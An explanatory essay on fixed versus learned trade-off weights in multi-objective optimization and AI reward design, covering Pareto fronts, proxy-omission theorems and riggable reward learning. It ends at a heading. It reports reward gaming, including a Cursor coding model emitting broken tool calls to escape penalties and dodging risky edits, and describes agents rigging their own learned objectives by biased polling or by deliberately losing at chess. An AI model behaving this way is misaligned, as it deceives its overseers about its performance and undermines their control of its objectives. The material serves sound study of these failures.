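# Fixing objective trade-off weights before deployment versus learning them from feedback afterward

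## Trade-off weights and the two ways to set them

A system that pursues several goals needs a rule for trading one against another. For example, a chatbot should be useful and avoid doing harm, and a transport budget has to serve both speed and safety. Each goal is called an *objective*, and *scalarization* combines the objectives into one overall score. The *weight* of an objective is the number of points that one unit of it adds to that score. The most common method multiplies each objective by its weight and adds the results. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on optimization software that people steer by conversation, traces this weighted sum to Zadeh in 1963.

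Designers, officials or legislators can set the weights before a system goes into use and keep them until someone deliberately revises them. These are *fixed weights*. *Learned weights* are estimated from people's choices, ratings or votes, and the estimate keeps being updated while the system runs. Engineers choose between the two when they train an AI system on several rewards. Economists face the same choice when they decide how much an extra dollar should count for a poor household relative to a rich one (a *welfare weight*), and governments face it when a formula divides a budget.

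### Three plans and one weight

Suppose a town can build one of three roads and scores each plan on two objectives, speed and quiet. Plan A gets 9 for speed and 2 for quiet, or (9, 2) for short. Plan B gets (6, 6) and plan C gets (2, 9). Let w be the weight on speed, somewhere between 0 and 1, and give quiet the remaining 1 − w. The totals are:

- A: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w
- B: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6
- C: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

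B beats A when 2 + 7w is below 6, so w must be less than 4/7. B beats C when 9 − 7w is below 6, so w must be more than 3/7. B, the middle plan, therefore wins only when w is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Above that range the town builds A, and below it the town builds C.

A small change in the weight matters only if it changes which road the council builds. The council builds the same road whether it sets w at 0.6 or 0.95, but raising w from 0.56 to 0.58 replaces road B with road A.

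### Compromises that no weight selects

If plan B were slightly worse, at (5, 5), its total would be 5 for any w. The totals for A and C always add up to 11, since (2 + 7w) + (9 − 7w) = 11, so the better of those two is always at least 5.5, and no weight would select B. Yet neither plan is better than B on both objectives, because A is noisier and C is slower. Many residents might prefer B, but a town that ranks plans by weighted sum would never build it, whatever value of w the council chose.

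The *Pareto front* is the set of options that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. All three plans lie on it, including the weaker B, but the weighted sum never selects B. On a graph of the plans, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. Maximizing the total means moving that line outward to the last point it touches. B sits in a dent between A and C, so at every slope the line passes B before it reaches the last point. *ParetoChat* uses the standard terms, calling A and C *supported* and B *unsupported*.

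*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of material layouts, states the general result as two theorems. If every weight is positive, any outcome the weighted sum selects lies on the Pareto front. Conversely, each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights if the attainable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set (one without dents). Many practical problems don't meet this condition. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) varied the weight on a test front that curves inward and obtained only the two endpoints, jumping from one to the other. The town's choice likewise jumps from (2, 9) to (9, 2) as w passes one half.

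Learning the weight does not remove the problem. A program that estimates w perfectly from residents' votes can still choose only A or C, and if its estimate hovers around one half, it will switch between these opposite extremes as votes come in. The compromises are missing because the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, and no value of w gives B the highest score. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the missing compromises to static weights and proposes varying the weights during training. This may well improve the course of training, but it does not change which options the weighted sum can select.

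Mixing the extremes does better than choosing the compromise, at least when the choice recurs. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Repeating the compromise earns 1 per step on each objective, while alternating between the other two averages 1.5 on each. Even if later rewards count for less, alternating is better on both objectives provided a reward one step away keeps more than half its value. In the town example, a coin toss between A and C yields (5.5, 5.5) on average, which beats B's (5, 5). If the town can toss coins, B is no longer on the Pareto front and the dent disappears. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states more generally that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy, but only where randomized policies are available.

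But the town builds only one road, so the coin toss gives it A or C, never the average of the two. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes judging a policy's average outcome from judging each possible outcome and then averaging those judgments. Suppose a resident's satisfaction equals the lower of a road's two scores. Judged by its average outcome, the coin toss is worth 5.5 to that resident and B is worth 5. Judged by the road that gets built, the coin toss is worth 2 and B is still worth 5. The two calculations always agree under a weighted sum, which makes the distinction easy to overlook. Roijers and colleagues also doubt that anyone should choose a patient's treatment by coin toss, whatever the averages are.

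The Tchebycheff formula can reach B without a lottery. It selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal of (9, 9) and equal weights, A falls 7 short on quiet, C falls 7 short on speed, and B falls only 4 short on each, so B wins. Roijers and colleagues report that this formula can reach every point on the front with suitable weights. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, describes a cruder method, which sets a minimum for each criterion and discards any option that falls below one before any weighing. In this example, a minimum of 4 on both criteria leaves only B.

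Standard reinforcement learning algorithms require the score of a sequence of actions to equal the sum of the scores of its steps. This is true of a weighted sum but not of nonlinear formulas, so convenience explains much of the weighted sum's popularity. The choice of formula is also a value judgment, because it determines whether a very fast road can make up for a very noisy one.

### Units and effective weights

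A weight is meaningless unless the units of the scores are stated. If we take the original plans, with B at (6, 6), and measure speed on a finer scale that doubles every speed score, the plans become A (18, 2), B (12, 6) and C (4, 9), though the roads are the same. Equal weights used to select B, but now they select A, which gets 10 while B gets 9 and C gets 6.5. A speed weight of 1/2 on the new scale is equivalent to 2/3 on the old one, and B now wins when the speed weight is between 3/11 and 2/5.

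An indicator's influence on a weighted score also depends on its variance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who scores staff by the plain average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the score, or 78 percent, and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these, apparently a slip, since the three shares have to add up to one.) Giving all three indicators the same variance does not guarantee them equal influence. If teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of about 0.66 with the final score, against 0.23 for publications, so a researcher on the staff could fairly complain that equal weights do not make publications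 count equally.

Paruolo and colleagues then examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the measured influence of the components. In most cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of nonnegative weights would have given the components the importance the developers had announced. Language-model training has the same problem, since reward scores for different objectives can have very different spreads.

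British guidance deals with spread by tying each weight to the options being compared. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, warns officials never to derive weights from importance alone. Safety matters greatly in a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should count for little in the choice. Officials should instead ask how much the gap between the worst and best options on each criterion matters, a method known as *swing weighting*. Even then, modest changes in the weights can reverse the ranking. In the supplement's worked example, weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent put one option ahead of another by 85 points to 78.5, but weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent put the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5.

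If the right weight depends on the range of options, as it does in swing weighting, a fixed weight can become outdated when the options change, even if people's values stay the same.

### Agents, policies and what the designer knows

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. It gradually improves its *policy*, the rule that maps each situation to an action, to collect as much reward as it can over time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with a *vector*, a list with one reward per objective. The value of a policy is then also a list, so A, B and C could be three policies for a delivery robot instead of three roads.

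Some researchers think the list is unnecessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that a single number, summed over time, can express any goal. Roijers and colleagues reply that converting multiple objectives into a single reward requires specifying the scalarization and then building an ordinary single-reward problem whose solution agrees with it. They describe three scenarios in which one of those steps is impossible, impractical or unwise.

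With *known weights*, the designer knows w before training starts. If the formula is a weighted sum, the agent can train on the weighted reward using ordinary methods. Problems arise only with nonlinear formulas, because their scores do not add up over time.

With *unknown weights*, w becomes known after training but before use. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that trades delay against pollution. The market price of pollution credits changes, and making a new plan every day would take too much computing. Instead, the planner can prepare a *coverage set*, a collection of policies that includes a best one for every possible w, and look up the right policy once the price is known.

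In *decision support*, nobody states w. Software works out the candidates and people choose among them, which Roijers and colleagues consider much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs in advance. For example, members of a committee considering a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view may be unable to put a number on the view, or may not agree on one. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a seriously ill patient who must weigh the chance of a cure against the side effects. However, if the software keeps only the options that score highest under some weighted sum, the committee never sees the (5, 5) plan.

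Weights can also change during use. Hayes and colleagues call this the *dynamic utility function* scenario and illustrate it with military purchasing. A submarine may take more than ten years to build, and the government that ordered it may lose office long before delivery. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) builds an agent for changing weights and tests it in a simulated mine, where it digs for two ores and burns fuel. The weights are the day's prices. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy, much as the town's weights fall into three. A single neural network takes the current prices as input alongside the image of the mine. It trains on each stored experience under today's prices and again under prices from some earlier day, so that it retains what it learned for old prices in case they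 return.

In that experiment someone gives the agent its new weights, so it has to follow them as they change but doesn't have to find out which weights people want. *Spectral Souping* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, explains that finding out is hard because a user's weights on qualities such as brevity and accuracy are generally unknown until the interaction begins, and the system may have only a few steps to estimate them. Hayes and colleagues describe two ways for people to supply this information. In *interactive decision support*, the agent asks the user to rank possible solutions while it is still learning. In *review and adjust*, the user picks a policy, reconsiders the choice before the policy runs, and may even add an objective. Their example is a city that discovers high pollution around a school and decides to count pollution there separately.

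### Four arrangements that look alike

People who contrast fixed with learned weights often run together where the numbers come from and when the numbers move.

Designers can choose the weights themselves. In one comparison run, Lu and colleagues gave a weight of 0.5 to the accuracy of a model's answers and 0.25 each to brevity and clarity, and kept these weights fixed throughout.

Designers can also learn the weights from people and then freeze them. Economists might infer a welfare weight from a survey and publish it in a manual. An AI company might train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an output, use its predictions to train a chatbot, and release the chatbot without training it further. Although these weights come from feedback, after release they behave like any other fixed weights. They can become outdated, and users can't change them.

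Policymakers often revise weights at set intervals. For example, a law might require them to review a funding formula every five years. The weights are fixed between revisions, and they still count as fixed across revisions if a person has to approve the new numbers. But automatically loading the latest estimates on a schedule is a slow form of learning.

Under continuous updating, the weights change with each batch of feedback, so people's behavior affects the trade-offs the system makes later. This gives users, and anyone who wants to manipulate the result, more influence than the other three arrangements do.

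A system can also keep learning from feedback while its trade-off weights stay fixed. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests edits to programmers and retrains on their responses every hour and a half to two hours. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make a suggestion exactly when p exceeds 25 percent. The designers chose that threshold, which sets the trade-off between helping programmers and distracting them. The model can learn to estimate p from millions of accepted and rejected suggestions, but it can't learn from them whether programmers would prefer a different threshold, such as 40 percent.

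Conversely, a robot's weights can change without the robot learning anyone's preferences. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes a four-legged robot's policy and trains a second network to adjust the weights according to the robot's current state. The humanoid robot in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) changes its gait smoothly when the experimenters switch its weights mid-trial.

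### Drift, gaming and hidden value choices

Three kinds of failure serve as tests of the two approaches. *Drift* is a growing gap between the weights in force and those people would endorse, because circumstances, preferences or the estimates have moved. *Gaming* means raising a score, or shifting the weights, without delivering what the score was meant to measure. A *hidden value choice* is a trade-off built into a system that nobody stated or approved as such. Some hypothetical cases:

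| | AI system | Cost-benefit analysis | Budget formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | A coding assistant keeps its launch-day balance of speed and caution after its users take on riskier work. | The official value of an hour's travel stays put while incomes and habits change. | A school formula goes on using need weights from an old census. |
| Gaming | A chatbot flatters its users to win higher ratings. | A project's sponsor picks rosy passenger forecasts. | A district moves pupils into a category that carries more money. |
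| Hidden value choice | An engineer's penalty term settles how much helpfulness to give up for safety. | Adding up dollars unweighted treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor. | A flat payment per town favors small towns, and no one debated that. |

Fixed weights become outdated when people's preferences change, and Hayes and colleagues point out that an agent trained for one trade-off then needs retraining. Learned weights can follow the change, but they can also move away from what people want when the feedback is noisy or comes from an unrepresentative group.

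Gaming depends on a difference between what people value and its *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases from a coding model that Cursor updates from user responses as often as every five hours. The training process at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by producing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Staff noticed and changed the reward each time. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks more readily than a simulation does. That is plausible, though their evidence includes only tricks the company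 caught. In both cases the model exploited a reward that designers had written, so gaming does not require learned weights.

Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice of adjusting rewards and penalties until the agent's behavior looks acceptable, because engineers must guess at preferences that belong to someone else, such as the government in charge of a reservoir. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the objection to the discount factor, which few people think of as a weight. An agent multiplies a reward by this number for each step of delay, so a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 9 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 3.5 at 0.9. Designers usually treat the discount factor as a technical setting, but it can determine whether an agent walks past a small nugget of gold to reach a large one. Vamplew and colleagues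 would train policies for a range of settings and let the user choose among the results. Learning weights from feedback also involves hidden value choices, since someone still decides whose responses count as feedback and which clicks count as approval.

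## Proofs about fixed objectives that leave something out

If the town had scored its roads on speed alone, it would have built road A whatever weight it gave to speed, because quiet would not have counted in the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, such an omission can do unlimited harm when a capable optimizer keeps improving the things that are scored.

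### Four attributes and a proxy for two

In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the person's *utility*, a single number for how good a state of the world is, rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person can't describe all L attributes to a robot, so they give it a proxy that depends on only J of them. The robot then changes the world step by step, bringing the proxy as close as it can to the highest value that resources allow.

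Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The argument holds for any proxy that increases with each of its J attributes, however it weighs them. Better weights, whether a designer sets them in advance or a program learns them from feedback, still leave the attributes the proxy omits at their minimum values.

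Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website's recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The proxy is highest when these two are each √50, or about 7.1, and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1.

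The site starts out with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it plenty of diversity and well-being. With invented starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a gradual shift of attention goes like this:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

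Up to the second row, utility rises with the proxy. After that, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility, and the last step adds 0.14 to the proxy while taking 1.86 from utility. But if the site had begun with 1 of everything, its utility would have risen from 4 to 14.1, so an incomplete proxy can be much better than none.

### When the loss has no limit

A utility of 14.1 is disappointing but hardly catastrophic. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a much worse outcome. For any level of utility, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least that good must be *compact*. Here, this means roughly that moving far enough in any one direction leads to a state that either exceeds the limit or is worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each further unit of an attribute then adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

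Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u, then optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

The proviso about falling far enough matters a lot. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, shows this with a smaller example. Utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the optimizer ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the floor for beauty is −10, it ends with 4.32 of happiness and a total of −5.68. With the lower floor,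 the optimizer gives up 10 more units of beauty for 0.07 more happiness, because the proxy ignores beauty. With a floor of −100, the total would be about −96.

The recommender example can't go wrong in this way, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance of Theorem 2. A diversity of −7 has the same square as a diversity of 7 and so uses as much attention. The optimizer therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and utility stops at 14.1.

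Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't by itself imply that things get worse overall. For example, starting from 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, with a floor of 0, optimizing happiness alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level, and an incomplete proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

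Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some neglected attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, this condition implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves utility lower than it is today. In the recommender example, three attributes alone can give a utility of at most 17.3, so a site already above 17.3 will end up worse off under any proxy that omits an attribute. This result seems more useful to me, since a designer can at least ask whether the present state meets the condition. Like the original theorems, it concerns the long run and doesn't give a time by which the proxy will start to do harm.

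### Leaving out an objective and misjudging its weight

Leaving an objective out gives it a weight of zero, so only the floor limits how far it falls. When the floor is low, this can do more damage than giving the objective too little weight. Suppose the proxy in Neth's example includes beauty but counts happiness three times as much. The optimizer ends with 3.91 of happiness and 2.32 of beauty, a total of 6.23 where 6.64 was possible. Even if happiness counts a thousand times as much, the total falls only to about −1.3, and lowering the floor to −100 changes nothing. At some point, losing another unit of beauty would lower the proxy by more than the happiness gained would raise it, even with beauty at a thousandth of its proper weight.

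When floors are high, a wrong weight can lower utility as much as leaving out an attribute. If the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue three times, utility ends at 17.3, the same as if the designers had left one attribute out and weighted the rest equally. If revenue counts ten times, utility ends at 12.8, which is worse than leaving out both diversity and well-being.

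*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls such errors *misweighting*, meaning that the proxy covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, for example the importance of a short commute relative to avoiding hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions. Theorems 1 and 2 don't cover misweighting, as Neth pointed out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) has since filled part of that gap. It considers proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. If the attributes can vary only within a bounded range, optimizing such a proxy leads, at worst, to the worst point on the Pareto front, and some proxy does lead there. In the recommender example, that point has 10 of one attribute and none of the others, which gives a utility of 10, half of the best possible.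 The paper's own example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

The result proves that such a proxy exists but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, does not give the probability that training would produce one. It also shows that a proxy that lists everything at least leads to the Pareto front, and that the worst feasible state lies on that front only if the set of options is oddly shaped.

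*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compares leaving a quality out of an evaluation with giving it the wrong weight. In its model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and evaluators measure only some of them. The agent's behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the designer wants. If each has half the influence, a quality with a true weight of 1 that nobody measures has an effective weight of 0.5. If evaluators measure that quality but give it a weight of only 0.2, its effective weight is 0.6. Unmeasured qualities therefore always have the lowest effective weights relative to their true weights, and they get too little effort.

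Wang and Huang also claim that, if effort is equally productive everywhere, a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when evaluators overrate it. This is wrong as stated, because all the qualities share one effort budget. For example, three qualities might each have a true weight of 1, while evaluators give the first a weight of 2, the second a weight of 4, and ignore the third. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the first gets 26 percent of the budget instead of the ideal third, even though evaluators doubled its weight.

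A proxy can also contain something that nobody values for its own sake. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent earns a large reward M for reaching a final goal, then must wait a very long time before it can earn M again. If the proxy mistakenly adds a much smaller reward, M/20 per step, for staying at an intermediate stage, the agent does best to stay there forever and never reach the goal, because M averaged over a wait of more than twenty steps is less than M/20 per step.

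### Why the list stays incomplete

Putting everything on the list would avoid the problem in Theorem 2, but reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Economists and lawyers have long studied why contracts are incomplete, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their explanations to AI. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts don't, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, because thinking through and drafting every clause is expensive, and because courts can't verify some of the things that matter. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

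Incomplete contracts often work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such norms to draw on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to give AI systems access to these outside norms. They don't think designers can do this by writing the norms into the reward, which would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

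Their account also bears on how to weigh the objectives that are included. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, weaker incentives on the measurable tasks may be better. For instance, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving in favor of test scores. The right weight for a measured objective thus depends on what is missing. The analogy is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary may still want to teach well, whereas a program that simply maximizes its reward behaves the same if the designer halves every reward.

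Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact creates a new way for the work to go wrong. If every pair interacts, there are at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from at most 91 percent to at most 10 percent. This depends on every interaction needing its own check, and a test of the finished product may well cover many interactions at once.

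*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum number of bits of information that a designer must supply before a very capable agent can safely maximize a fixed objective based on outcomes. The minimum applies whether the designer writes the objective by hand or trains a reward model on people's choices and then freezes it. It equals a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The minimum rises as that chance falls because the designer has to supply alternatives for the cases where the agent can't bring that outcome about.

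The size of this bound depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, and an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would score around 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than a third of a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive figures by assuming that describing a single safe outcome may take terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but people generalize much more freely than that.

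Testing a proxy before use doesn't solve the problem either. Cross and colleagues describe a junction with two railway switches and four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent may agree with people about the other three settings but rate the crash highest. If the test tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, this agent passes and will then choose the crash.

### Changing the proxy along the way

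Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the proxy's list of attributes short but changing which attributes are on it. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have 1/14, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy to begin with. If each rises to 1.5, diversity and well-being have to fall only to 6.91, and utility rises from 16 to 16.8. Once diversity and well-being become the scarcer pair, they should replace revenue and engagement in the proxy. Like the swing weights in British guidance, sensitivities depend on the current situation and are a poor guide to an attribute's general importance.

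Theorem 3 is that, near the current state, any change that raises a proxy built from the J most sensitive attributes also raises utility. The person can extend this guarantee as the state changes by reviewing it at regular intervals and choosing a new proxy each time.

This guarantee requires an *efficient* optimizer, one that lowers a neglected attribute only when doing so helps the proxy. Without that assumption, the robot might raise revenue slightly while needlessly wiping out diversity. The person's strategy with the best worst-case outcome is then to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

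The world must also change slowly enough for human review to keep up. If the proxy is safe within a distance of 0.5 from the current state and the robot can move the state by 0.1 an hour, someone has to review the proxy at least every five hours. That person must remain free to change it, since the proof assumes that the robot doesn't block the change or manipulate the person who decides on it.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the person must know and report the sensitivity of every attribute, including those left out of the proxy because nobody could measure them. Neth objects that someone who knew all this would hardly need a proxy, and I find the objection hard to answer. The theorem shows that changing the list of attributes can work in principle, but it assumes that the measurement problem that made the list incomplete has been solved.

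Even when all the requirements hold, the improvement can stop early. With values of 3, 3, 3 and 8.54, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so a proxy limited to two attributes can't single out the most sensitive ones. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though utility is only 17.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process reaches the best state if the proxy always pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one and the robot holds all the others constant. This requires the robot to avoid side effects on things that nobody has described to it.

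Neth suggests a more modest procedure: people watch only whether things are getting better or worse overall, stop the optimizer when they get worse, and try another proxy. This requires far less knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. People may also notice a delayed harm too late or blame the optimizer for a decline it didn't cause.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) turns a similar idea into a training method. A designer writes a rough proxy, such as average speed for traffic control, which an agent might maximize by having cars block the highway on-ramps. People then say whether they prefer the behavior of an agent trained on this proxy or that of a reference policy, without having to state a sensitivity. The method uses these preferences to correct the reward only for steps that the proxy rated too highly. Marklund and colleagues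 also expect an agent to do better if it keeps updating its objective as it deals with people, but they leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

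## Proofs about objectives learned while the system acts

Updating an objective from feedback can add things the designers left out, but it also lets the system shape its own objective. Suppose the town has a program that polls residents to learn w, the weight on speed, then picks the road with the highest weighted total and records that total as the program's score. If the program polls everyone and learns that w is 0.5, road B wins with 6 points. If it polls only motorists and learns that w is 0.9, road A wins with 2 + 7 × 0.9 = 8.3 points. A program that maximizes its score will poll only the motorists, because the best available road scores higher under a lopsided weight than under a balanced one.

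*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows which learning procedures an agent can exploit in this way. The agent learns a reward function and maximizes it at the same time, during its single life, so anything it does to earn reward may also change what it learns.

### A child asks a parent for advice

The main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child receives a reward of 10 after adopting the banker's reward function, compared with 1 after adopting the doctor's. Whether the child can exploit this procedure depends on what the child believes about the parents, even though the procedure itself stays the same.

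If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, the child asks the mother, because that leads to a reward of 10 rather than 1. The child learns nothing by asking, since choosing a parent also chooses the career. Armstrong and colleagues call a procedure *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it may end up with.

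If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each career has a probability of one half, whichever parent the child asks. The procedure is then *unriggable*, because no action changes the average reward function at any stage.

Suppose instead that the child knows the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. The right career is then a fact about the world before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it, so the procedure is *uninfluenceable*. In general, an uninfluenceable procedure has a rule that assigns each possible world a reward function (or probabilities over several), and the agent learns only by working out which world it is in.

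The case with four equally likely combinations fails this stricter test because no rule can fit the world where the mother would say banking and the father would say medicine. A child who hears "banking" from the mother becomes certain of banking without knowing the father's answer, so the rule must link this world to banking. But a child who hears "medicine" from the father becomes equally certain of medicine, so the rule must link the same world to medicine instead.

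A procedure for learning the weight in a weighted sum is unriggable exactly when the program's actions can't change the average weight it will learn. Even then, the program may score highest by using the smallest and least reliable poll. Suppose half the town's residents would set w at 0.9 and half at 0.1. Polling everyone gives 0.5, and polling one random resident gives 0.5 on average. But road A scores 8.3 at a weight of 0.9 and road C scores 8.3 at 0.1, so the program scores 8.3 by asking one resident and only 6 by asking everyone.

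### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues give a starker example of an unriggable procedure that an agent can still manipulate. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays White and earns 1 if White wins. On tails it plays Black and earns 1 if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the procedure is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway because it then earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

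Every uninfluenceable procedure is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable procedure there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every possible history. Since the agent maximizes average reward, its best behavior is the same under both.

The case of the four equally likely combinations shows how this works. Write R_B for the banker's reward function and R_D for the doctor's, and link the worlds to these mixtures:

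- Both parents say banking: 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D
- The parents disagree: 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D
- Both parents say medicine: 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B

A child who hears "banking" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees. The average of the first two mixtures equals R_B, as in the original procedure, and the same holds for the other three possible answers.

The theorem also applies to the chess procedure. Because that procedure is unriggable, it has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent that learns by the equivalent will still lose on purpose. The equivalent treats the coin as if it might have landed differently had the agent chosen the other action. Being uninfluenceable therefore doesn't guarantee that the designers linked the right facts to the right objective. A completely fixed objective is also uninfluenceable, since the agent has nothing to learn, but it can still leave out most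 of what people value.

A riggable procedure can also lead an agent to give up reward for certain. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine. If asking the mother takes 1 point off the reward in either career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father is better by both reward functions, 10 against 9 by the banker's and 1 against 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with unriggable procedures never give up reward for certain in this way, while every riggable procedure leads to it under some relabeling of its reward functions.

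### The answer people would have given

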